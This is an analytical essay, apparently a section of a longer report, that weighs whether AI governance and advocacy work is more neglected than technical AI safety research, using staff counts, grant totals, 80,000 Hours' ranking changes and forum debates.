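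Other parts of the old review have also become separate careers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* recommends work that had few openings three years earlier. According to 80,000 Hours' podcast feed, *Narrations*, a review of US electoral politics came out in March 2026 and one on field-building in April. In November 80,000 Hours published a review of AI safety in national security, warning that people in these jobs may lend legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI.

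It is unclear whether 80,000 Hours still has a general review. A 2026 version of its site menu has a single entry for "AI governance and policy", next to entries for advocacy, field-building, security and hardware. But the national security review refers readers to companion reviews on US government policy, technical governance and AI security, not to a general one. 80,000 Hours has probably either retired the old review or turned its page into a heading for the new ones.

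Courses and career guides now direct people to each other. The reviews of technical governance, US government work and policy research all list BlueDot's course among their top recommendations. BlueDot's 2023 syllabus assigned an 80,000 Hours review on China, and BlueDot lists 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among its alumni's employers. 80,000 Hours recommends Coefficient Giving as a place to work and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. These connections make it much easier for newcomers to find a way into the field than it was in 2021. They also mean that a recommendation from one of these organisations is not independent evidence that another's programme works.

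## Is governance work more neglected than technical research?

In its November 2021 profile of AI policy work, 80,000 Hours argued for choosing governance on the grounds that strategy and policy were as important as technical research but had far fewer people working on them. It estimated that technical AI safety had perhaps 20 to 50 full-time researchers, while "only a handful" of people worked on strategy or on policy with a long-term perspective. It did not count people working on nearer-term policy, where much work was already under way.

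### The arithmetic

Turning those headcounts into advice requires an assumption about how quickly returns diminish. Suppose each doubling of a field adds the same amount of value. An extra person then adds value in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people already in the field. If "a handful" means 5 and the technical field has 35 people, the midpoint of the range, an extra governance researcher adds seven times as much value as an extra technical researcher. If the technical field has 20 or 50 people, the ratio is four or ten.

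This only works if the two fields are equally important and equally easy to make progress in. It also depends on how quickly returns diminish as a field grows. If value grows with the square root of the number of people, the factor falls from 7 to about 2.6. In a very small field, each new person may even add more than the last at first. According to the profile, nobody had yet formalised the key questions and mentors were scarce, so a sixth governance researcher might have achieved less than the formula implies.

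The headcount of a handful was probably out of date when 80,000 Hours posted it. The same profile mentions needing to be among the top 30 or so researchers, which suggests a larger field, and Clarke guessed 60 people only two months later. The number may come from an earlier version, since the argument goes back at least to 2017, when Brundage called policy and strategy "just as important" as technical research and relatively more neglected.

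### Newer counts

In September 2025 a writer on the EA Forum and LessWrong updated his 2022 estimates of the field's size. He listed organisations, looked at their websites and guessed how many full-time staff at each worked on AI safety. His estimates rose from 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022 to about 600 and 500 in 2025. "Non-technical" covers policy research, advocacy, forecasting and a few other things, so it is a little broader than governance.

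The table applies the 1/n rule to these figures. The last two rows rearrange the 2025 count using its own list of organisations.

| Count | Technical | Governance | Value of one more person in governance, relative to technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2021 | 35 | 5 | 7.0 |
| 2022 estimate | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 2025 estimate | 600 | 500 | 1.2 |
| 2025, without government bodies | 550 | 415 | 1.3 |
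| 2025, with evaluators counted as governance | 500 | 600 | 0.8 |

The government bodies are the European AI Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, which has both technical and governance staff. Leaving them out makes little difference to the comparison, but how the evaluators are classified matters more. METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute's technical staff test models for dangerous abilities, and the 2025 count treats all 100 of these people as technical researchers. But designing such tests is also a standard example of technical governance, which 80,000 Hours now covers in a separate review. Counting these people under governance instead is enough to make technical research the more neglected field.

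Other organisations also fit both categories. Epoch AI appears in both of the writer's lists. FAR.AI, which he counted as purely technical, announced a "technical governance division" in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, alongside a plan to expand its technical team from 15 researchers to more than 30. The division is meant to work with think tanks and governments to turn technical findings into policy, so its staff could reasonably count as either technical or governance workers.

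Some of the governance staff may not belong in the count. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks of transformative AI, and expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The list also includes AI Now, which focuses mainly on the present-day power of technology companies. Counting only a quarter of the staff at all three would raise the factor from 1.2 to 1.3.

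It is harder to decide whether to count company policy teams. The list includes ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none at Anthropic, where it includes 40 technical researchers. Adding ten for Anthropic would hardly change the ratio of governance staff to technical researchers. But a company's policy staff may spend part of their time opposing rules that other people in the field want, so counting them could make governance look less neglected when their opposition creates more work for everyone else.

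Both totals are probably too low. An academic at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at 18, compared with 10 on the list, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. Other people work on safety without using the term or belonging to a safety organisation. If the count misses about the same share of technical and governance workers, the ratio is unaffected. The growth since 2022 is less certain, because the writer also found more organisations in the second count. But governance has certainly grown. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period.

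These factors are so close to 1 that most people would do better to ignore them. Someone who would be 30% more productive in technical research should choose it even on the plain 2025 estimate, and differences in aptitude are often much larger than that.

### Who gets the money?

Funding is another measure of neglectedness, but the figures are less complete. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset that runs to June 2026, adds up individual grants by subject. Governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million, about 1.3 times as much. The ratio of technical to governance staff was close to this two years later.

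The rise was uneven. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found CSET, three times the total for governance in 2023. The dataset also has a third category, field-building, which received a total of $326 million, more than any other. That total includes government money for the UK institute, much of which presumably paid for technical work. Grant totals also understate spending on technical research, because companies such as Anthropic pay their own safety researchers.

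The sums have since grown much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026. These totals combine technical safety, security and field-building, with no separate figure for governance. The largest grants it names went mostly to technical work, including $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving has also hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

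Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers thirteen funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. It doesn't divide the money by type of work either, but some of the newer large funders clearly favour governance. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit whose only named AI programme is governance, expects to give up to $100 million. The Astralis Foundation plans to give about as much, for international cooperation and for safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia. Governance is no longer as short of money as it was in 2018. These totals don't show whether it gets a smaller share than technical research in 2026, though the Resolution and Redwood grants make that likely.

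### The August 2024 change of ranking

80,000 Hours was relying much less on headcounts by the time it ranked governance above technical research. In August 2024, its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of career paths and technical safety research down to second. Only one of the nine reasons it gave was plainly about neglectedness, namely that governance was still the less developed field. Another was closely related: AI companies were now resisting rules meant to reduce risk, so more people might be needed to argue for those rules.

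Several of the other reasons were about opportunity. Governments seemed more willing to act than a few years before, and there were many more jobs. Policy positions inside the main AI companies had turned out to matter. Experts were increasingly excited about technical governance, and 80,000 Hours knew many people with strong technical records moving into policy because they thought they could do more there.

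The rest were about importance. Governance could reduce dangers that alignment research doesn't address, such as catastrophic misuse, stable totalitarianism or the suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thought these might make up most of the risk, though it was highly uncertain. Competition between developers was intensifying, so somebody might have to deliberately give safety researchers more time. If those researchers made a breakthrough, it would probably take rules to get every company to use it.

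Some of these reasons weaken the old argument. More jobs make the field easier to enter, but the field becomes less neglected as people fill them. It also becomes less neglected as technical people change careers to join it. 80,000 Hours could still be right about the ranking, but its case now depends mostly on how much governance can achieve. It also called the boundary between the fields blurry and said that technical research would easily be the best option for many people.

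Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated how much governance might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He first put the risk at about 45% if the world made roughly its present effort, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. In 2026 he raised the second figure to about 19%. Even the smaller drop is very large, but these are one person's judgements, and part of the benefit comes from technical safety work that the slowdown would leave time to do.

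### The complaint on LessWrong

In the April 2025 post that prompted Habryka's count of LessWrong submissions, two writers gave three reasons to shift resources towards governance and outreach. The first was that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups, had turned from technical research to public communication. The second was "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, even if every system does what its owner wants.

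Their third reason was that sceptics had underestimated how well outreach works. ControlAI, a British advocacy group, had emailed members of the UK Parliament without an introduction, got 60 meetings and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement about extinction risk. Those who agreed to meet were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. The result is good evidence that politicians will listen, but signing a statement commits them to much less than voting for a law.

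Habryka disputed that LessWrong neglected governance, but other readers agreed that it did and tried to explain why. One said that people who wanted to do governance had already joined campaign groups such as PauseAI and had little use for status on a forum. Another noted that several well-known policy writers published on Substack and didn't repost their work to LessWrong. A third thought the habit on LessWrong of saying whatever is true, regardless of the social consequences, was incompatible with effective politics, though someone replied that ControlAI had succeeded by being frank.

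These explanations matter for judging whether governance is neglected, because a forum's front page is a poor measure of how many people work on a subject. If the most capable governance people have stopped posting, governance will look neglected on the site while the community is putting more into it.

The most practical reply came from a lawyer who thought the main shortage was of people who understood both policy and technical research. At a meeting on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, she had asked the panel about encouraging mechanistic interpretability, and most of the experts had never heard of it. When someone proposed a separate forum for policy, she worried that it would leave policy people without anyone to correct their technical mistakes.

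Another reader blamed a shortage of governance training beyond the introductory courses. A review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field similarly found that the route into policy was less robust at every stage, while technical research had strong programmes for training junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. So the two fields may need different kinds of people, even if they are equally short of them. An experienced researcher might contribute more in technical safety, and a talented beginner could find it harder to get started in policy.

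### Doubts about policy work

Ngo's 2018 post, *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy*, came out of a debate about this choice. Ngo favored policy work, and he wrote the post partly to explain the views of his opponent, Ben, which he found interesting. They had been looking for a "double crux", a point that would change the mind of whichever of them turned out to be wrong about it. They couldn't find one about policy itself, and after a lot more discussion they traced their disagreement to broader beliefs about where impact comes from. That suggests a more accurate count of the people working in each field wouldn't have settled the matter for them.

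A more common doubt is that policy work, and advocacy in particular, may do harm. A 2022 LessWrong post urged more people to "buy time" instead of doing technical research, and readers objected that people would do the outreach badly and that it would backfire as a result. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, thinks governments in a hurry to act will lock in bad rules. Ngo himself has since warned that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can feed the race to build AI, as when worries about AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

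If they are right, a low headcount is no reason to join. Neglectedness magnifies an extra person's effect, whether good or bad, and a clumsy newcomer can do more damage in a small field than in a large one. But Ball's argument depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover near 50% will accept a fair amount of bad regulation to reduce it, but Ball thinks the chance is much lower.

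### Is advocacy the neglected part?

Jason Green-Lowe thinks the important shortage is within governance. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. In a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that the field had too many researchers and too few advocates to promote their ideas. Using job titles and public biographies, he counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

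The count leaves out government employees, technical alignment researchers and CAIP's own ten staff. Even if all ten were advocates, the ratio would still be 3.1. Green-Lowe also calculated that if all the researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective as professional advocates, the ratio would fall to a little under 3.

He compares the field to a building crew. It makes sense for a crew of a thousand carpenters to employ a surveyor, who makes all of them more efficient, but if a crew has five surveyors and only one carpenter, a surveyor should learn carpentry. He thinks advocates are the carpenters, since AI companies will behave differently only if somebody changes their incentives.

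Green-Lowe also writes that the value of governance work is something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P the power of the advocacy. If each rises in proportion to the number of people working on it, an equal split of his 258 people is best and would raise the product by 48%. The formula therefore supports a large shift towards advocacy, but not his further claim that advocates should outnumber researchers. That claim also requires his separate argument that the field has already done most of the abstract research it needs. The doubters' view is consistent with the formula too, because stronger advocacy makes things worse if the ideas are bad enough that Q is negative.

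The broader 2025 count gives roughly the original factor of seven if technical research is compared with advocacy alone. The list has 600 people in technical research and only 79 non-technical staff at organisations it classes as advocacy, a factor of 7.6. But almost any narrow specialty looks neglected beside a whole field. The same list has eight people working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, which gives a factor of 75. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes the decline of that work to donors no longer finding it convincing. A small headcount may mean that people have overlooked a specialty, or that they considered it and weren't persuaded.

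CAIP's history is open to both readings. Green-Lowe reported that traditional donors had declined to fund it and that it would close within 30 days without more money, and it later closed. In a later account, CAIP blamed both its own mistakes, including in hiring, and funders who preferred research and set too high a bar for advocacy. One outside observer called it among the best organisations of its kind in Washington, while another had reservations and pointed out that CAIP had admitted its reputation had worsened. One organisation's failure to raise money is weak evidence about advocacy in general, particularly when the person describing the problem was asking for donations.

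Opinion has since moved towards Green-Lowe's view. In February 2026, before a meeting of leaders of existential risk work, 58 of them each chose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. The organisers had invited people with broadly similar views, and some had already read memos arguing for particular priorities, so the result reflects the views of one influential group rather than the whole field.

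Funders still have reservations about some governance work. Manifund reports that a main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund wants to pay for efforts to restrict AI, including liability laws and speed limits. But the organisation that runs the fund's grant rounds doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

In mid-2026 the head of a French think tank repeated Green-Lowe's argument on LessWrong and proposed at least one advocate for every researcher, and possibly three. His strongest evidence was that of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Compared with its opponents in industry, advocacy could be badly short of people even if it had as many as technical research.

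He disclosed that he has the same conflict of interest as Green-Lowe. A professional policy advocate who mostly agreed with him objected to treating research as competing with advocacy. The advocate wrote that data about audiences had made a real difference in corporate lobbying to when and how to approach politicians, and that some messages about AI could be worse than saying nothing. Someone who studies which messages work would count as a researcher in Green-Lowe's ratio, though the job is meant to make advocates more effective.
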